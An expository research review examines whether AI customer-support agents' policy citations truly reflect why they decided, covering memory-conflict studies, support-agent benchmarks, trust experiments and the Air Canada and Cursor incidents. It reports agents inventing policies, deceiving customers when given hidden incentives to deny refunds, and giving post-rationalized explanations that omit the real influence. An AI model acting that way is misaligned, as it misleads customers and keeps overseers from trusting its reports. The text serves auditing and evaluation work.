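An edited article contradicts the model's memory, but the original may have agreed with it. The test therefore shows what the model does when the two conflict, which may differ from what it did before. An agent that first took "21 days" from memory might switch to 17 after reading the edited article, and the test would wrongly count the original answer as based on the article. Alternatively, the agent might have taken 21 from the article but then rejected 17 because it remembers the real limit. The measured share could therefore be too low or too high.

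Studies suggest that models resist real documents less often than some early substitution tests implied. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that open models got wrong from memory, then supplied genuine passages with the right answer. The models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. These wrong answers were probably less firmly fixed than well-learned facts, which would make them easier to correct. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* offers some support for this. When reminded of its earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed a contradicting document on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference between the two groups.

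Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appeared in the passage. The sentence "many shops allow 30 days, but our limit is 21" in a help article could therefore lead an agent to answer "30 days", even though it is clear to a person.

Conflicts may also be rarer in ordinary use than in test collections. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-3.1-8B's verdict on a claim before it saw any evidence with the evidence it then received. The two conflicted for 97% of the supporting evidence in one artificial collection and 71% of the refuting evidence in another, but for 58% of the supporting evidence retrieved from the web. The web evidence concerned claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, so the 58% rate can't be applied to a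 help centre, where conflicts are probably much less common.

How the source is edited also affects whether the model follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two earlier studies. In the first, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, and in the second, they followed the document about 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the coherence of the texts. Researchers in the first study swapped one name in a text that otherwise still fitted the original, while those in the second used newly written passages. If the shop changes "21 days" to "17 days" but leaves the example with 22 March, the agent has a good reason to distrust the article.

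Because of this objection, the 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B can't be read as the share of its original answers that came from memory. The objection matters less to a company that wants to know whether its agent will follow a new rule. If the shop really cuts its limit from 21 days to 17, the agent will face the same conflict as in the test, because its training data won't have changed.

### Tests on larger commercial models

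The largest model in the citation experiment had 14 billion parameters, and Abbas and colleagues did not test whether the rise continues in larger models. Other researchers have run related tests on larger models but did not check citations.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* placed one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These figures give no sign that large models favor their memory over a document, but the models knew only 46 to 62% of the answers without help, so in many cases they had little memory that conflicted with the sentence. When Claude and GPT-5.5 had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, they followed the false sentence only 84 to 85% of the time. Instructions had a much larger effect. All five models in the study followed the sentence every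 time when told to use only the document, while Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it in 6 to 8% of cases when told to use their own knowledge.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that such an instruction doesn't always work. They told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage and ignore its own beliefs. Its accuracy was still about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with its memory. One such claim was that a dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The 17-day limit is much more plausible, so the loss for a support agent should be smaller.

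Models accept some absurd claims without this resistance. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of medical trials with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the results. Even when the prompt urged them to be sceptical, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average. The researchers also changed the treatment in the question, so a model asked whether bowling balls worked had no remembered trial result to compare with the report. That may be why it accepted the result.

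A model's memory can also affect an answer without appearing in it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and other numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, keeping each text consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. All nine models in the study did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed with the text. Yet when they got such a question wrong, they gave the original answer only 1 to 3% of the time. Abbas and colleagues' method would discard most of these errors as undecided, because they contain neither the old fact nor the new one.

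Tighidet and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the facts. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced facts approached half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Changing one number in a familiar policy also mixes original and replaced facts, so a model may answer less accurately from it than from a wholly invented policy.

### Tests on company policies

Apparently, no published experiment has changed a value in a company's policy and then checked whether both a support agent's answer and its citation reflect the change. Two benchmarks for support agents come close.

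*τ-bench* (2024) removed the policy. An agent running on GPT-4o then completed 56.8% of retail tasks, down from 61.2%, and 10.8% of airline tasks, down from 33.2%. The retail rules were simple and close to common sense, so the agent could mostly act correctly without reading them. It couldn't guess the airline's baggage allowances, which depended on membership level and cabin class. An agent could guess a shop's customary 30-day limit, so the shop would need to change the number to find out whether its agent uses the article.

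*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) gave a fictional airline its own thresholds and deadlines, so that an agent couldn't succeed by relying on what airlines usually do. It then revised some of the rules in several stages. All the support agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that searched the company's original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones. For agents that worked from rewritten summaries of the policies, the gap was 3 to 7 points. The benchmark scores what an agent does with each request, and doesn't test whether a citation shows the basis for the decision.

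Devanathan and colleagues attribute the larger gap to old versions of the rules left among the original documents. An outdated answer can therefore come from the company's own files. In a related test, they deleted the clause that named the team responsible for one type of request. Agents built by six of the seven systems then sent every such request to a team that appeared only in a retired note. If the shop's agent still answers "21 days" after the limit has changed to 17, staff should search the old documents before assuming the answer came from the model's memory.

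## Tests of decisions that cite a company policy

When a support agent says that the return period is 21 days, an article that gives this limit is enough to support the statement. A refusal "under clause 4.2" can't be supported by the clause alone, because no clause mentions this customer or her headphones. The facts of her order are also needed, and the clause must be the right one for her case. The wording also implies that the agent refused because of the clause.

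### Four conditions for a policy citation

Suppose clause 4.2 of the shop's terms of sale says that customers who change their minds may return electronics within 21 days of delivery. The shop delivered the headphones on 4 June. The customer asks to return them on 29 June, which is day 25, and the agent refuses under clause 4.2. That citation has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | Met if | Not met if, for example |
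|---|---|---|
| The clause exists | The current terms contain clause 4.2 with its 21-day limit | The agent invented the clause, or the shop has since deleted it |
| It governs the case | The customer has simply changed her mind | The headphones are faulty, and another clause covers faults |
| The agent applies it rightly | The agent counts 25 days from delivery | The agent counts from the order date, or overlooks an extension the shop granted |
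| It drove the outcome | The agent refused because the return was late | The agent refused because of a note about frequent returns |

An auditor can check the first three conditions from the terms, the order and the reply. Checking the fourth, the causal part of a faithful citation, takes an experiment. The shop could rerun the case with an earlier return date, without the note on the customer's record, and with both changes. It should run each version several times.

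| What the refusal depends on | Day 25, note | Day 25, no note | Day 15, note | Day 15, no note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness only | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Lateness and the note together | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The note only | Refused | Accepted | Refused | Accepted |
| Either one | Refused | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

The customer receives the same message on day 25 in all four rows. If the refusal depends only on the note, clause 4.2 is a pretext, even though it exists, governs the case and justifies the refusal. If the refusal depends on both the note and the clause, the citation is true but leaves out the note.

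This test shows whether lateness mattered. Finding out where the agent got the limit would take a substitution experiment on the clause.

### How CliniCARE-Bench scores policy citations

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested citations of rules in medicine. Sixteen AI systems reviewed the hospital records of real patients to answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The test had 25 types of question, with 30 patients for each. The possible verdicts were yes, no, and two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. The systems could search a shared collection of clinical guidelines and other standards, and cited them by document and line number.

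The benchmark scores these citations in three ways. A program checks that each cited document exists and that the line numbers are valid. A language model, GPT-5.5, then judges whether each cited passage supports the claim attached to it. Finally, a program compares the cited documents with a list of those that govern the question, which experts drew up in advance. It calculates the share of cited documents that are on the list and the share of listed documents that the system cited.

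| System | Citations that resolve | Passages that support the claim | Cited documents that govern | Governing documents cited | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 74.7% | 78.6% | 58.6% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 56.4% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.5% | 46.7% | 77.1% | 62.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 99.8% | 55.9% | 89.9% | 44.3% | 65.3% |

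Across all 16 systems, at least 95% of citations pointed to a real document, but the share of cited passages that supported the claim ranged from 47% to 81%. The true support rates may be somewhat higher, because judges sometimes failed to credit citations that repeated the passage almost word for word. Good citations also didn't guarantee correct decisions, since GPT-5.6 Luna had the best support score but one of the lower rates of correct verdicts.

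Each system also cited only between 41% and 70% of the governing documents. The shop's agent would make a similar omission if it cited clause 4.2 but never mentioned the clause on faulty goods. A company would need to score clauses rather than whole documents, because if all of the shop's rules are in one set of terms, an agent that cites any clause has cited the governing document.

### Scoring whether the rule was applied rightly

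None of these three scores measures whether a system applied the rule correctly. Chatrath and colleagues measure that separately, by checking the system's verdict and comparing its steps with those that clinicians required or prohibited for each type of question. One prohibited step is treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place, which is similar to counting a return period from the order date.

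When the researchers counted only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited step, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the system. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%. In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but the records contained no test of it, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection. The right verdict was that data was missing. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer, and seven of them said there was no infection. The three systems that gave the right verdict documented none of the required steps.

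Similar errors occur in customer service. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a Claude agent assessing a request to backdate a subscription refund. The agent made both required checks, found no record of a cancellation and saw that the conditions for a refund were "incomplete". It then reported the request as blocked, when it should have deferred it. In the same way, a missing delivery date doesn't show that a return is late.

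Even a benchmark's reference answer can reach the right outcome for a bad reason. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an airline case involving a passenger on a delayed flight. To qualify for compensation, she had to want to change or cancel her booking, and she needed a high enough membership level, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. The reference solution checked only her membership level, found that it was too low and offered nothing. She was flying business class, so she met the second requirement, but refusing was still defensible because she hadn't clearly asked to change or cancel. An agent that refused her because of her membership level would therefore get full marks for the outcome, even though the reason it gave her was wrong.

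### Taking all the policies away

In another experiment relevant to the fourth condition, Chatrath and colleagues gave five systems the same 148 cases with and without the collection of policies. Without the policies, accuracy changed by −4.7 to +2.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The systems may therefore have needed the documents they cited less than their reports suggest. However, they could also have got the rules elsewhere. The kidney question named the published criteria and explained how to choose the patient's baseline value, and the models may have remembered the thresholds from training. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, so the cited passages may still have influenced the verdicts when they were available. The result suggests that a company testing whether its agent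 relies on a published clause should keep that rule out of the agent's standing instructions during the test.

### Changing the customer's manner

A company can also test the fourth condition by changing something the policy treats as irrelevant. Suppose the agent refuses a calm customer's late return under clause 4.2 but accepts an angry customer's return with the same dates, calling it an exception to the clause. The clause and the order were the same, so they can't fully explain the different outcomes. The clause may be part of the basis for the refusal, but it isn't the whole basis.

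This reasoning holds only if both customers give the agent the same facts and the policy does not itself make persistence relevant, for example by allowing a second review for anyone who objects. The difference in outcomes must also be larger than chance would produce. If an agent refuses 70% of the time regardless of the customer's manner, running it once with each customer will give different outcomes in 42% of comparisons (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

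In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the customer's manner while keeping the task fixed. The customer-service part of their study has 132 policy items, such as whether to accept a return or restore a cancelled service. Another model played the customer, either neutrally or as one of eight personas. For example, one persona gave up early, one became frustrated after a refusal, and one wanted to know the reason for the decision. For each item, all eight persona conversations began with the same question and the same first reply from the agent.

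The customer's manner had little effect on how often the agents decided wrongly. Across the 14 models in the main analysis, the average rate of wrong decisions was 8.3% with the neutral customer and between 7.7% and 11.5% with the personas. The difference was small even though the researchers had chosen items and personas partly because a customer's behaviour had changed outcomes in a pilot run. These averages could hide changes in opposite directions on individual items.

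The customer's manner had a larger effect on how conversations ended. Only 1.3% of neutral conversations failed solely because of a wrong ending, compared with 9.0% for the customer who wanted a reason and 7.7% for the one who gave up early. The customer who gave up early often left before the agent could complete a required handover. The customer who wanted a reason was often handed over when the policy didn't provide for it. In one item, a service had disappeared from a customer's plan by mistake. All 20 models restored it, but when she asked why it had happened, 17 passed her to a manager instead of closing the case.

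The study did not test whether decisions changed while the cited clause stayed the same. Its task grade covers the decision, the required look-ups, the actions taken and the ending, but not citations. For the customer who wanted a reason, a judging model scored whether the agent gave the rule or reason behind the outcome, and the average was about 75 out of 100. But this judge couldn't see the policy or the agent's look-up results, so an invented rule could have scored well. In the case of the restored service, Gemini 3.8 Flash told the customer that the error had occurred during an update, but nothing in its records supported this.

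The order of the agents' actions is more revealing. In 3,564 conversations, the agent made the right decision but didn't follow the required process. In 27% of these, it made a required look-up only after the decision, so that look-up can't have influenced the decision. Most of the skipped look-ups concerned the customer's membership level, which usually didn't affect the answer, so these process failures are weak evidence of bad decisions. The shop could still check the order of actions in its own logs. If its agent announces a refusal and only then searches for clause 4.2, the citation is post-rationalized unless the rule was already in the agent's input.

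### When the clause leaves the decision open

Some policy clauses don't determine an outcome. Amazon's return policy requires items to be in "unused condition", which leaves open whether a customer can return headphones they have tried on. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) built 40 return requests around such ambiguities and had four models handle each request with ten simulated customers. The possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a handover.

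All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. When the researchers repeated some of the cases, pairs of runs by the same model agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 but only 28.6% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Human annotators disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible, so much of the variation probably comes from the policy itself.

Borkakoty and colleagues also gave the agent different personas. In all four models, agents with a "direct" persona refused most often and those with a "very helpful" persona refused least often. The policy was the same throughout, so the refusals can't have been based on it alone. The customer's personality had a much weaker effect. More neurotic and extraverted customers did slightly better relative to the company's interests, and more agreeable ones did slightly worse. The strongest correlation was 0.11.

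An audit of the replies might miss all of this. A judging model rated how well the agents' messages were grounded in the policy text, and GPT-5 averaged at least 4.83 out of 5 whatever the outcome. If a clause is vague enough, an agent can cite it equally well for a refusal or a refund. "Refused because the item is not unused" is then true but may be incomplete, since the shop's instruction to be direct may have decided the outcome. The shop could reduce the problem by defining "unused", so that the decision depends more on the clause.

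### Following a rule and citing it truly

Most benchmarks of policy adherence measure whether an agent does what the rules require. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called JourneyBench, which uses 703 support conversations in three domains to score how well an agent follows procedures with several dependent steps. With an agent design that explicitly controlled which part of the policy applied, the small model GPT-4o-mini outperformed GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that adherence depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

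If the shop's software, rather than the model, compares the dates and blocks late returns, the shop knows why a return was refused without testing the model. Citing clause 4.2 then gives the real reason for the refusal, as long as the code matches the clause.

An agent may follow clause 4.2 in every case but link to the wrong clause, or cite clause 4.2 correctly but refuse for other reasons. An agent can also seem to follow a rule that it ignores, if the rule makes no difference to the cases in the test. For example, a shop that tested its agent only on returns made within ten days would not learn whether the agent applies the 21-day limit. In *VAKRA*, Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) gave agents policies about which sources they could consult. The models succeeded on 16.7 to 40.7% of questions where the policy didn't affect the right answer, but on only 2.4 to 17.1% where it did, for example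 by making the question unanswerable. GPT-5.5 dropped from 40.7% to 4.9%.

Another possible test is to read the agent's logs for signs that a customer persuaded it to break a rule. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes instructions for this. The reviewer first looks for a rule that clearly bears on the request, and stops if there isn't one. She then checks whether the agent's final action violated the rule after the customer pushed for an exception. The log can show that the violation followed the pressure, but only a rerun with a customer who doesn't push can show whether the agent would have broken the rule anyway.

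### Slipping a hidden reason into the input

Researchers have tested models' explanations of their answers in a similar way. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers C only with the hint, the hint influenced the answer. They then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer in prompts for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases in which the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1's did in about 39%.

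*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests something similar on support agents that use more recent models. Its cases cover eight kinds of service, including refunds, subscriptions and insurance claims. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and they scored only the cases where it answered correctly. They then gave the agent a private business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie, and had it talk to a simulated customer.

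On average, the 18 models made false claims in about a quarter of these conversations, but they differed greatly:

| Model | Conversations with a false claim |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 to 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 to 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 to 54% |

The ranges cover customers who began with different levels of trust in the agent. The rates include any false claims the models would have made without the incentive. The researchers measured those claims in separate control conversations.

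The false claims were often invented policies. In the study's example, an agent denies a refund by making up a rule about opened packages. Outside debt collection, 82 to 96% of the lies in each kind of service included a false policy. Those figures include conversations in which the researchers had told the agent to lie. Agents that lied without being told to invented policies less often, so the figures don't give the rate for ordinary support agents with a business incentive.

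An invented policy fails the first of the four conditions, so the shop can catch it by checking that the clause exists. It is harder to catch an agent that cites a real clause when a hidden incentive influenced its decision. The study didn't test for that, and it didn't measure whether agents disclosed the incentive, which a hint experiment would measure.

### How far a policy citation resembles an explanation

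An agent that says "Refused under clause 4.2" gives a reason that may leave out what changed the outcome, like the explanations in hint experiments. The similarity is closest when the agent says it refused *because* of the clause. "Clause 4.2 allows us to refuse" is not a claim about the agent's reasoning, so it can be true even if the note about frequent returns decided the case.

The two also differ in ways that make it risky to apply the 25% and 39% figures to citations. Those models were writing out their reasoning, where one might expect to find every important influence. A support agent writes a short message to a customer, and the shop may have told it not to mention internal notes. The agent could then be leaving out the note because it was told to, and its reasoning might still mention the note openly.

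A policy citation, unlike an explanation of a quiz answer, also gives the customer a rule to hold the shop to. Even if clause 4.2 played no part in the agent's decision, she can use it to show that the agent miscounted the days.

The shop can run its own hint experiment to look for refusals that depend on a note the customer never sees. It would take past requests that the agent accepted, add a note such as "this customer returns a lot" and run them again. Any new refusals beyond chance variation would be due to the note. The shop could then count how many of those refusals mention the note and how many cite only a policy clause.

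## What citations do to customers: experiments and disputes

Customers can't rerun a support agent to find out what its reply was based on, but they may assume it was based on the source it links to. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people thinking aloud while they used ChatGPT. One of them, who knew a lot about language models, said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Most research on how people respond to such links concerns general questions to chatbots and search engines. The evidence from customer support comes mainly from disputes.

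### How much a link raises trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. Each participant asked ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the software cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over it. Some participants saw addresses that a search had found for their answer, while others saw addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

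Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with none.

The paper's abstract says the increase in trust held even when the citations were random. The reported results support this only weakly, because they don't include a direct test of all answers with random citations against answers without citations. In the closest comparison, answers whose random citations participants checked averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

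The regression commands that Ding and colleagues published also treat the ten ratings from each person as independent. Someone who trusts one answer will probably trust the next, so the true uncertainty is larger. If each person's ratings were correlated at 0.3, for example, the standard errors would almost double. The increase from relevant citations would remain significant at the 5% level, but the difference between relevant and random ones would not.

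The software found the relevant citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. So none of the citations in this experiment could have influenced the answers, and unfaithful citations caused the whole increase in trust.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a smaller effect in a much larger sample. They showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, or 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% for the relevant citations in the smaller study.

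Li and Aral then replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not significant. But only two questions had an irrelevant link, and the estimate for those is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the whole benefit of having links. This matters for support agents because their bad links usually open but lead to the wrong article.

### Why people who check trust less

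Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation's number and seeing the address was enough to count as a check. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked.

This doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because participants chose when to check and may have checked the answers they already doubted, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. Participants' ratings of later answers did not change significantly after a check, even when the check revealed a random address. That is consistent with the doubt coming first, but 193 checks are too few to rule out a modest effect of checking on trust.

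Men, liberals and city dwellers checked citations more often. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of those checks may have been accidents, since a moving mouse is more likely to cross one of five citation numbers than a single one.

### How often people open a source

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI-written summary, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and didn't collect the summaries until April, by which time some may have changed.

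People open citations more often when researchers ask them to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed answers from nine AI systems. They used ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked on only about 12% of them. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI system. They opened a source for 26% of the answers that included sources, but 189 people never opened one.

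| Study | What people were doing | How often they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Searching Google for their own purposes | 1% of visits (clicks) |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating answers to their own questions | 10% of answers (mouse over the number) |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging ChatGPT's answers | 12% (clicks), 22% (mouse over the reference) |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Answering hard questions with AI help | 26% of answers (clicks) |

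People may think they check more than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US users of AI, most of whom said they verified answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true, since people can also verify an answer by running their own search. A customer returning expensive headphones has more reason to check a citation than someone searching out of curiosity, but none of these studies measured support chats.

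### Whether opening a source helps

The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time, which participants weren't told. Some answers, chosen at random, came with three links to real, mostly accurate pages. When answers included no explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. Good sources therefore improved people's judgement somewhat, even though most people didn't open them.

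When the system was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. The participants who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with.

A help article that states the return period should be easier to check than those pages, but customers could still misread it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people anchored on a chatbot's answer and treated a single agreeing source as enough. Visiting more outside pages did not predict better accuracy. A customer who has just read "30 days" in the agent's answer might open the electronics article, see "many shops allow 30 days" and stop reading before reaching the shop's own limit.

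Showing the evidence beside the answer may help more than a bare link. In a lab study, *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that expand in place to show excerpts from the source, and participants made substantially better corrections to AI-written claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that show how a chatbot derived a claim from data. In two experiments with 90 people each, these citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. A support agent could similarly quote the sentence that states the 21-day limit.

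Any extra trust customers place in an answer because it has a link may not last. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that showing sources or confidence levels had small effects on perceptions, and that these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. A customer who asks about a return learns this when the shop accepts or refuses her parcel.

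### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's reply that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. In the reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to an Air Canada page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

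Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also linked to the right page.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and relied on contract terms that it didn't produce. The tribunal said the first argument amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and described this as "a remarkable submission". News reports often wrongly attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline.

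The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all of this. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

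Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the estimated bereavement fares. With interest and fees, the total was $812.02. The damages should apparently have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two $10 addition errors.

Anyone who opened the link could have seen that the reply was wrong, although the decision doesn't record whether Moffatt opened it. But an audit of citation precision might have missed the error, because the link was attached to the statement that Air Canada offers reduced bereavement fares, which the page presumably supported. The false statement about applying after travel had no link, so it would have lowered citation recall instead.

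So if the shop's agent promises 30 days next to a link to the 21-day article, the shop can't count on the link to protect it. It is less certain how widely the decision applies. Business Law Today notes that the decision doesn't come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The decision also doesn't explain why the chatbot gave this advice. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. The false rule could have come from an old script, an outdated policy or a language model. The tribunal didn't need to know which, because the claim depended on what the chatbot told Moffatt and whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

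### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, users of the AI coding tool Cursor found that switching between devices logged them out. Some wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they were told, in an email signed "Sam", that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

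Sam was an AI support bot, and the policy did not exist. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, wrote on Reddit that the email was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, reports that he attributed the logouts to a fault in how the software managed sessions. By then the story had spread among developers, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, though Goldman doesn't give a number.

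Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer, whereas the published quotations from Sam's email name a rule but no document that customers could check. Customers learned that the rule did not exist only because some of them complained in public and the company answered. Requiring the bot to link to an existing policy before stating a rule might have stopped the email, though the bot could still have linked to an unrelated policy.

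Truell explained which bug caused the logouts, but not why the bot answered as it did. Device limits are common in software subscriptions, so the model may have repeated a rule from its training data. It may equally have made up a reason that fitted the complaint, and the reports don't show which happened.

### Average effects and single cases

The shop can use the experiments to roughly estimate how many customers would notice a mistake. Suppose the agent tells 1,000 customers that they have 30 days and links to the article that says 21. If they opened links at the rates in the studies that counted clicks, between 10 and 260 of them would open the article, and the other 740 to 990 would not see the 21-day limit there. The shop can't tell from the experiments how many of those customers would then send a parcel too late, or what it would owe them.

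Disputes show that such losses happen, but not how common the losses are. Moffatt's case reached a tribunal because Moffatt had lost several hundred dollars, kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for months. Most people with a smaller loss would probably give up. Some mistakes may never lead to a complaint. If the shop's agent wrongly says "14 days", a customer on day 18 may keep the headphones without learning that she could have returned them.

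Neither the experiments nor the disputes show how much it matters to customers whether a citation is faithful. An experiment on trust couldn't easily measure this, because customers can't tell a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one.

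## How citation rules are written, and how one deployed agent performed

A company can try to prevent post-rationalized citations when it designs its agent, but most of the usual design choices only make it more likely that the cited source exists or supports the answer, not that it influenced the answer.

### Whole articles or exact passages

The developer first decides how much text a citation points to. In its guide to citation formatting, OpenAI compares whole documents, blocks such as a single contract paragraph, and ranges of lines. It recommends blocks for most systems because they are easier for models to cite than lines and more useful to readers than whole documents. For the shop, a block could be one clause of its terms.

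Salesforce's *Add Citations in Agent Responses* describes a format that links to whole articles and has no field for the supporting passage. Each citation holds a web address, an optional label and record ID, and the start and end of the part of the reply that it supports. In Salesforce's example, one link covers 309 characters of a reply about phone batteries, including the introduction and the first of two suggestions. To check that text, a customer would have to search the linked page.

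*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reports that its much shorter citations cut the time people needed for fact-checking by almost 50%, with little effect on accuracy. But a short citation can still be incorrect or support only part of the sentence it is attached to.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from four medical guidelines and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For the best models, the share of fully supported claims was 72 to 78%. When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, the model had usually added a detail that wasn't in the quotation. For example, Opus 5 said that a pregnant patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but the text it quoted recommended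 the aspirin without giving a starting date.

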